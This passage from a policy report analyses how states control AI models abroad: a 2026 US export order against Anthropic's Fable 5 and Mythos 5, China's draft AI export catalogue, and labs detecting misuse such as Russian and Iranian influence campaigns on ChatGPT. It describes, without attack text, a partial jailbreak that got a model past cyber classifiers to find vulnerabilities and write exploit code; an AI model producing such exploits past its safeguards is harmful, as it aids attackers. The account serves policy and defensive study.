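Victims of surveillance that uses a lab's model would also usually lack an ally like WhatsApp. Pegasus broke into WhatsApp's service, which gave the American company both a reason to sue and a strong claim. If police feed a model messages they have already intercepted, they may not have touched any American company's servers except the lab's.

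An AI supplier has even less control than NSO if the model's weights are on the customer's own machines. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that Pegasus exploits, so customers depend on NSO for new ways into phones and soon lose access if it cuts them off. A language model keeps working without such updates, so a police force that installed one last year can go on using it to sort intercepted messages for years, even if the lab cuts off all contact.

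## What happened when the United States put export controls on AI models?

When a lab runs a model on its own servers, its home state can cut off every foreign user with one order to the company. The United States first did this on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic, the San Francisco lab that makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both down for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had tightened the public model's safeguards for users in every country.

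### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the general public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that appear to involve help with a cyberattack.

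Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about the research, according to Gizmodo.

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He demanded that the company apply for a licence before any export of either model, "until further notice" (News Times 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report), and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

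Under the order, a Canadian on a student visa in Seattle needed a licence and an American on holiday in Toronto did not, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex. Reddie (2026) describes the organisations as major American companies and government agencies, and notes that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the public regained access on 1 July, the day after the government removed the controls on both models.

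After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access to the model.

### How serious was the bypass?

The public heard the government's case mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could give users "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls only because Anthropic refused.

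Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, the company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. It called the method a narrow *jailbreak*, a way past a model's safeguards that unlocks one particular behaviour. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviours. The company did not mention any earlier request to withdraw the model.

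Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order did not keep this help from foreign attackers, who could have got it from a Chinese company.

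Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and it chose the tests. But the government published no evidence of its own. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

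The best argument for the government is that it could not have known all this on 12 June. The public model had the same skills as Mythos 5, with filters restricting their use, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official who had just heard about a partial one might reasonably have worried that a worse one would soon follow. The evidence now public supports Anthropic's account of this bypass better than the government's, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

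### A licence requirement in a private letter

Published regulations normally set out which exports need a licence. The Commerce Department can also write to a single company to inform it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an *is-informed letter*. It takes effect at once, without public notice or comment, and the department does not publish it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issues a public rule. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Nvidia received some in 2025. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national in the world.

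Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation that lets BIS, the department's export control agency, require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation would support a ban on supplying AI models to those services, but it is much harder to see how it supports a ban on supplying them to a software developer in Canada.

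The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about it on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the act's process for consulting other agencies and the public before it identified the models as such a technology. Their twelve questions also covered the evidence, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted.

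### Is a reply from a hosted model an export?

International law was no obstacle to the order, because Anthropic is an American company. But the Commerce Department also needed authority from Congress, and the 2018 act covers exports. When someone in Nairobi uses a hosted model, however, the weights stay on the servers, which receive a question and send back text.

Under the *deemed export* rule in US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Iranian researcher, the engineer has legally exported them to Iran. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under the rule.

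The rule's application to Fable 5 depends on whether answering a question "releases" the model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it does not. BIS explained in 2016 that showing someone an item briefly does not necessarily release technology, and that potential access alone is not a release. The person has to learn something about the technology itself. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

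BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud services also count against the government. Mayer Brown adds a third, from 2011, and notes that all three were still on the agency's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Companies had built their businesses on the view that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the software.

The government would probably reply that giving a rival lab access to a model comes close to giving it the model, because a determined user can extract the model's abilities through its answers. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this.

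The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called *object code*. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should likewise not make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

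This argument is good for the student in Seattle but weaker for the user in Nairobi, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. A company that sends a program abroad exports it, even in object code. But when someone abroad uses the model, only the answer leaves the country, so the government still has to show that the answer itself is controlled.

Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and those items include some software for cyberattacks. If a model explains how to build such software, the company that sends the explanation to a foreign user has plainly transferred that information. This theory avoids the dispute about releasing the model.

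But this theory fits only some answers, since nobody needs a licence to send a foreigner a cover letter or a recipe. Lutnick required a licence for the two models rather than for dangerous answers, and he did not name the controlled items that those answers would help someone build. Under this theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

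Model weights are the easiest part of an AI system to fit into export law, because they are a file that somebody can send. A control on weights would not have applied to Fable 5's users, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights. The company might have needed some of those employees to repair the safeguards. The control list had an entry for weights, left over from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS deleted it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

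The Treasury has wider powers over services. Its sanctions on Russia already forbid American companies to provide certain cloud services there. However, those sanctions were issued under a different statute, which protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well count as such materials. The government probably could have defended a control on specific kinds of dangerous answers, but its case for controlling all foreign access looks weak.

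### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its supporters were mainly worried about rented chips, but the bill covers more than those.

The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control "remote access" by a foreign person to any item under American export jurisdiction. The definition covers use over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. A foreign student in Seattle using a model on a server in Virginia would fit this definition, as would a user in Nairobi. The Secretary would have to inform two congressional committees of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

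Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. They said the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* shows the House bill with the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, and there is no sign that it has moved since.

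If a model's reply counts as an export, or if the bill passes, BIS could put the police force that tracked down the dissident on its Entity List, as it did with NSO. The lab would then need a licence to let the force keep using its model. Under the older view of cloud services, listing the force would stop the lab from sending it the model's weights but not from letting it use the model over the internet.

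### Why no court ruled

Anthropic objected to the order in public but obeyed it and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to Fable 5 and had built its product around the model. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute and that the model's answers were protected informational materials, and it asked the court to block the order.

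The controls ended a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once it regained access. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the department can still send another such letter on the same theory.

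Legion might have lost anyway. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore must show that the department clearly exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was badly reasoned. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that a company in Anthropic's position may get a faster and better result by cooperating than by suing.

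### What Anthropic changed

The order formally controlled only access to the model, but Anthropic got it lifted partly by changing the model's behaviour. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified.

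Users in every country got the new filter, which Anthropic admits interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often than before. If the company is right that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous, programmers in Nairobi and Los Angeles now have a slightly less useful tool for very little gain in safety. The case is direct evidence that a home state can change how a model behaves abroad without any law about model behaviour.

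Anthropic also promised closer cooperation, partly by extending work it already did with the government:

- Officials will get earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, for testing before a broad release.
- The company will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the fixes.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
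- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

Lutnick mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" in his second letter but did not explain it. Anthropic's published promises are voluntary, and the company has not announced any penalty for breaking them.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to the tools people already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Had the scale existed in June, officials could have used it to check the Amazon finding before they acted. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the finding would have scored very low on the first measure.

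Anthropic also updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A lab with this information could obey a similar order in the future without shutting out Americans, but everyone would have to give up some privacy, and foreign users could lose access more easily.

### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

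President Trump had taken a gentler approach ten days before Lutnick's letter. His *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which a lab could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the lab would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough for the scheme to cover, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

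The president said explicitly that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Lutnick did not legally contradict this, because he relied on older export control powers. But labs could now see that the government might shut down a new model within hours of deciding it was dangerous. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but this had not protected it.

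The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if important labs decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. The Anthropic order probably made labs less likely to decline. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request, although no published rule required it. The company called the limited release a "short-term step" towards a wider one in the following weeks.

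### Speed without precision

Lutnick took Fable 5 off the market in an evening, whereas BIS took about a year to close the loophole in its October 2022 rules that let Nvidia sell slightly weaker chips to China. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer defends the quick suspension, arguing that if officials think foreigners may be gaining a dangerous capability, they should stop the release first and settle the technical facts afterwards. This is a serious argument for some kind of emergency power, because officials can't take back an answer once a model has sent it.

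The speed depended on luck as well as legal power. The government learned of the bypass because a large American company with access to the model had tested it and told a cabinet member. The speed also depended on Anthropic keeping the weights on servers it could control. If the company had published them, the same letter would not have affected copies people had already downloaded.

The order was poorly targeted as a response to the bypass, which affected Fable 5's safeguards. The organisations using Mythos 5 already had Anthropic's approval to use a version with fewer safeguards, so they did not need the bypass. Lutnick cut them off anyway, and Axios reports that this hurt allies' cyber capabilities. He could have limited the order to Fable 5 or set a deadline for a better filter. Sacks says the government did ask for a fix first, but neither side has published the request, so we cannot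 tell how much time Anthropic had.

It is also unclear why only Anthropic received such an order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model, which might have justified singling out the model, but Lutnick did not give that reason. The Pentagon was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out.

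A written explanation of the danger could have answered some of that suspicion, but the letter contained none. The public first read it four days later, when Bloomberg published a copy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, used the episode to argue that Congress should pass a proper framework for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The Senate bill under negotiation in September would at least let a developer challenge such a decision in federal court.

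## How does China control its AI companies' business abroad?

In October 2026, four months after the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, China proposed its own export controls on AI models. Unlike the American order, the Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using the models over the internet. But a company would need a licence to install one of the most powerful models on a customer's computers abroad.

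### Two export regimes

The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that nobody may export a prohibited technology, but a company can apply for a licence to export a restricted one. The catalogue mainly covers know-how, such as a design or a manufacturing process. In July 2025 the ministries added several techniques for making lithium batteries, which CSET took as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

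The other regime rests on the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. It covers weapons, nuclear items and dual-use goods, and like American law it can still apply to an item after its first sale. In April 2026, for example, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to seven EU organisations, including the Belgian gun maker FN Herstal, and forbade anyone outside China to pass Chinese dual-use items on to them (MOFCOM, 2026).

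The ministries based their AI proposals on the law behind the catalogue rather than the Export Control Law. They did not explain what would happen if a foreign buyer passed a restricted model to someone else.

### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Much of TikTok's value lies in the algorithm that chooses the next video for each user. On 28 August, two weeks after Trump's order, Chinese ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the country's list of restricted exports (CSET 2023). ByteDance now needed a Chinese licence to transfer its algorithm to an American buyer, which gave Beijing a veto over the sale. The change did not name ByteDance or prohibit the sale.

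The catalogue was only one reason that no sale followed. American courts blocked Trump's separate attempt to ban the app, and President Biden dropped that ban in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell or leave the American market. In January 2026 ByteDance gave up control of the American business but kept a stake of just under 20%, and it licensed the algorithm to the new company instead of selling it. Chinese rules also treat licensing Chinese technology for use abroad as an export, so ByteDance still needed Beijing's consent.

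### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. Its developers built it in China, and it attracted wide attention in the spring of 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the business for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The journalist 荣 (2026) writes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that several Chinese agencies began investigating less than two weeks after the deal became public.

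In April 2026, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

Beijing did not accept that the move to Singapore had put the company beyond its authority. By the usual test of nationality, a Singaporean company was selling itself to an American one. But the technology came from China, and a think tank at Fudan University criticised the move as an attempt to shed the company's Chinese origin. Chinese officials also had some leverage over the buyer, Meta. China blocks Meta's apps, but advertisers based there supplied about 11% of Meta's revenue in 2024.

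荣 thinks the Manus case helped push the government towards formal rules. New State Council regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, and a draft of the revised technology catalogue followed in October.

### What the draft catalogue covers

In Announcement No. 48, published on 16 October 2026, the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern solar panels and biomedicine. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the commerce ministry was already consulting major AI and chip companies by July.

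The annex to the announcement contains the thresholds, which 荣 sets out in detail. The main ones for models, agents and hacking tools are these:

| Technology | Restricted (licence needed) | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10^26 operations of training compute, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten for capability | Models trained on China's "core data" |
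| Agents | Agents that pass certain tests of planning, teamwork or tool use | High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Hacking tools | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | AI that generates and mutates malicious code |

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. A model is restricted if it meets any one of the three thresholds. A model of any size is also restricted if its developer trained it on "important data", a legal category one step below "core data". Chinese law reserves "core data" for information that bears on matters such as national security and the lifelines of the economy.

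According to 荣, three Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The third threshold is the hardest for a company to apply, because leaderboards rank models differently and change every few weeks. A lab may not know whether its model counts until after release.

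The tests for agents are unusually specific. An agent is restricted if it can break a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. A system is also restricted if it can coordinate 60 agents at once without losing too much speed or consistency. Another test covers software that makes fast decisions in changing conditions and beats 90% of people at standard games. 荣 points out that this test could cover the technology behind game-playing programs from Tencent and NetEase, though not the games themselves.

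The draft also restricts designs for advanced chips and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 of them.

### Registration before export

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue is in force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the listed technologies. The Chinese text from 商务部 (2026), the commerce ministry, gives four situations in which a company must do this:

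- It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses technology from China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever really controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry tells the company to register for some other reason.

The third of these describes Meta's purchase of Manus. The last gives the ministry a power somewhat like the American is-informed letter, except that the company has to register the export rather than stop it. The company must name the recipient and destination and state what the technology is for. It must also register an export that it had begun but not finished by 16 October.

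Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, and the announcement sets no penalty for getting this wrong. The ministry will therefore learn mostly about companies that want to comply. A large lab that depends on the government's goodwill has more reason to register than a small one selling quietly to a foreign buyer.

### Use is free, installation needs a licence

China's Ministry of Commerce explained its approach in answers to reporters, which the state broadcaster 央视新闻 published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). A company exports restricted technology when it moves that technology from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model abroad is therefore an export, but offering it through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) is not, because no technology moves.

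Some exports would qualify for an *automatic licence*, which the ministry expects to grant almost as soon as a company files. A Chinese company could use one to install a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad, where it keeps control of the weights. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) lists other qualifying cases, including joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards.

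| Situation | China's draft | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in Nairobi uses the model through an app | No licence | Licence |
| A foreign student uses it inside the home state | No licence | Licence |
| The developer runs it on its own servers abroad | Automatic licence | Licence |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence | Licence |

The American column covers only Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the 18 days that the order lasted, whereas the Chinese rules would be permanent and apply to every company. They would treat hosted access much as BIS did in its old advice to American cloud companies.

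China's exemptions leave two gaps. The ministry exempted "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, even though their weights leave the country, presumably because it thinks a small, compressed model reveals little. The exemption for hosted access also does nothing to stop foreign rivals from distilling Chinese models.

The line is less clear for hacking tools. The ministry's answer about apps and APIs concerned large models, but the draft lists AI that writes malicious code as a separate, prohibited technology. A company that sold foreigners online access to such a tool could argue that the technology had stayed in China. The ministry could reply that its exemption was never meant to cover prohibited technology.

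### A new open-weight model

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou trains a model with 3 trillion parameters and wants to publish the weights on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. The model is restricted because of its size, but people who have read the draft disagree about what the lab would have to do.

The announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 concludes that the open versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max will therefore face no real restriction, while ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed, gets no such exemption. On that reading, the Hangzhou lab would need no licence to release its weights. But the exclusion covers only technology that is already public, and the lab's weights are private until it releases them.

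On the other reading, the release itself is an export. The ministry put open-sourcing on its list of exports that qualify for an automatic licence, which would be pointless if a release needed no licence. The lab would apply, receive its licence quickly and then publish. After that, anyone could copy the weights or install them abroad without asking Beijing. This reading fits the ministry's words better, because under it both the automatic licence and the public-domain exclusion have a purpose.

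For now the lab needs no licence under the draft, but it probably has to register, since an open licence allows people abroad to use technology from China. On 22 October 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The report came six days after the announcement, so the process can be quick.

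English-language coverage made this sound more like official permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates the post as saying that the companies "obtained" rights to release and license their models. The Chinese post says only that they completed the registration and then the releases. The post did not identify the models, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, so it is not known whether the models were above the thresholds.

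An automatic licence would not help a lab that had trained its model on core data, because the model would be a prohibited technology, which nobody may export. A lab that publishes its weights usually keeps its training code and methods private, and it would still need an ordinary licence to sell those to a foreign company.

The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. The registration duty continues until a final version takes effect, whatever changes they make.

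### Technology leakage or harm abroad?

The commerce ministry gave two aims, preventing attacks that use AI-written malicious code and keeping AI under human control. Its spokesperson warned that such code could be used against infrastructure and government systems, and could endanger national and global security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The worry about hacking is probably sincere. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, reported in July that GLM 5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, described a government caught between this danger and its strategy of spreading open models around the world.

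Most of the draft is better suited to protecting China's technological lead than to safety. A global top-ten ranking shows that a model is valuable, but not what harm it can do. China would decide which models need permission to be exported using the same figure of 10^26 operations that California's SB 53 uses to decide which developers must test for catastrophic risks. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That could make sense for safety too, since an old model adds little danger when better ones are freely available. But the same promise covers solar panels, and Chinese analysts cited in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that the updates serve to prevent "the outflow of core technologies".

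A developer loses all control over a model when it publishes the weights, yet publication would get an automatic licence, while a sale to one known customer would need an ordinary one. This also suggests that the main concern is not what people abroad do with the model, since publication would then face the stricter rule. The arrangement makes sense for a government that wants Chinese models to become the world's standard but does not want a rival to buy the team and methods behind them.

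If the Nairobi patient's chatbot were Chinese, the catalogue would not protect her, because using an app is not an export. China's 2023 rules on generative AI would not help her either, since they do not protect foreign users. The police force that hunted the dissident could use a hosted Chinese model without an export licence.

Beijing would learn more if the police wanted to run an unpublished, restricted model on their own machines. The lab would have to register the buyer and the intended use, and under the final catalogue it would need a licence, so officials could stop the sale. But neither the announcement nor the ministry's answers list harm to people in the buyer's country as a reason to refuse. A police force that expected difficult questions could download an open-weight model instead.

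## Can anyone at home detect and stop misuse abroad?

Under China's registration rule, officials in Beijing will learn who is buying a listed model and what the buyer says it is for, but not how the buyer then uses it. Whoever runs the servers is best placed to see how the model is used and to stop misuse. In the public cases, though, companies mostly acted long after the misuse began, and often no law clearly required them to tell their own government.

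### Two influence campaigns on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. In one, Russians tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake research institute under an invented persona, Mia Clark, and recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for. In the other, Iranians invented seven journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranians placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

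OpenAI had an unusually good view of the Russian campaign because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. According to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), these reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the group probably controlled the institute. But the institute's unwitting staff produced most of its published work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that OpenAI mostly did not see the operators using its models to create campaign material. If the operators had written their reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have seen only a few forged documents and audio scripts, with little to connect them.

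The bans came too late to prevent much of the harm. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the Russian group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government had to deny it. The earliest article by the invented journalists dates from July 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI's announcement, though the Iranians may not have used ChatGPT from the start. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale, where few campaigns score above 2.

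OpenAI doesn't allow anyone to use its models from Russia, but the operators connected through VPNs, which make a user's traffic appear to come from another country. Banning an account doesn't stop the people behind it from trying again under new names or switching to another company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so one lab's ban may interrupt only part of an operation.

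The US government could order a lab to close accounts like these, as it showed when it cut off every foreign user of Fable 5. To use that power selectively, the government has to know which accounts to close, and it depends largely on the lab for that information. OpenAI says it shared information about both campaigns with "the relevant authorities", which could mean the FBI, the Bolivian government or both.

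### Who may hold an account

A lab's own rules can go further than its home state's law. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic does not offer its models, such as China. The rule applies wherever the business operates. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls it the first public ban of its kind by a major American AI company and estimates that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

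Anthropic's rule covered far more companies than the ownership rule that BIS briefly added to its Entity List in late 2025, because it applied even when the Chinese owner was not on any list. It also did not depend on trade talks with China. Its effect on a Chinese-owned business in Singapore resembled that of an export ban, though no legislature had voted for one.

Enforcement is harder. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes Chinese firms that still access Claude in ways that break Anthropic's terms but reportedly break neither American nor Chinese law. If so, Anthropic can close the firms' accounts, but American and Chinese prosecutors have no grounds to charge them.

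Anthropic looks for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and it tries to shut down services that relay requests through accounts abroad. A time zone proves little by itself, since Singapore and Perth keep the same time as Beijing. The company could learn more about who opened an account by checking identity documents, but not who is using it. Ownership is easiest to check when a large customer signs a contract in its own name, and much harder when an employee uses a personal account for work.

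Anthropic also gave distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers) as a reason for the rule. A lab can limit how many requests an account makes and investigate unusual patterns, but some requests made for distillation will look like those of a busy, honest customer. Closing the account cuts off further answers, but the rival keeps those it already has, and any model trained on them runs on machines that neither the lab nor its home state controls.

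### What Microsoft could see

In August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this. Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had announced that its own reviewers and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms.

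Microsoft opened a new review nine days after the article appeared. In September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had studied Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other internal documents. They had found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the article.

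The investigators never opened the ministry's files. Smith said that Microsoft does not look at customers' content in this kind of investigation, and acknowledged that some of the *Guardian*'s sources had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments. A home state could change those commitments, for instance by requiring cloud companies to reserve a right of inspection in contracts with foreign security services. There were also practical limits, since Microsoft could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a separate government cloud that other companies supported.

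The unit did not wait for the result before acting. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to an excerpt from the *Guardian*'s report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. The unit lost a supplier through Microsoft's decision, but it may have kept all its data.

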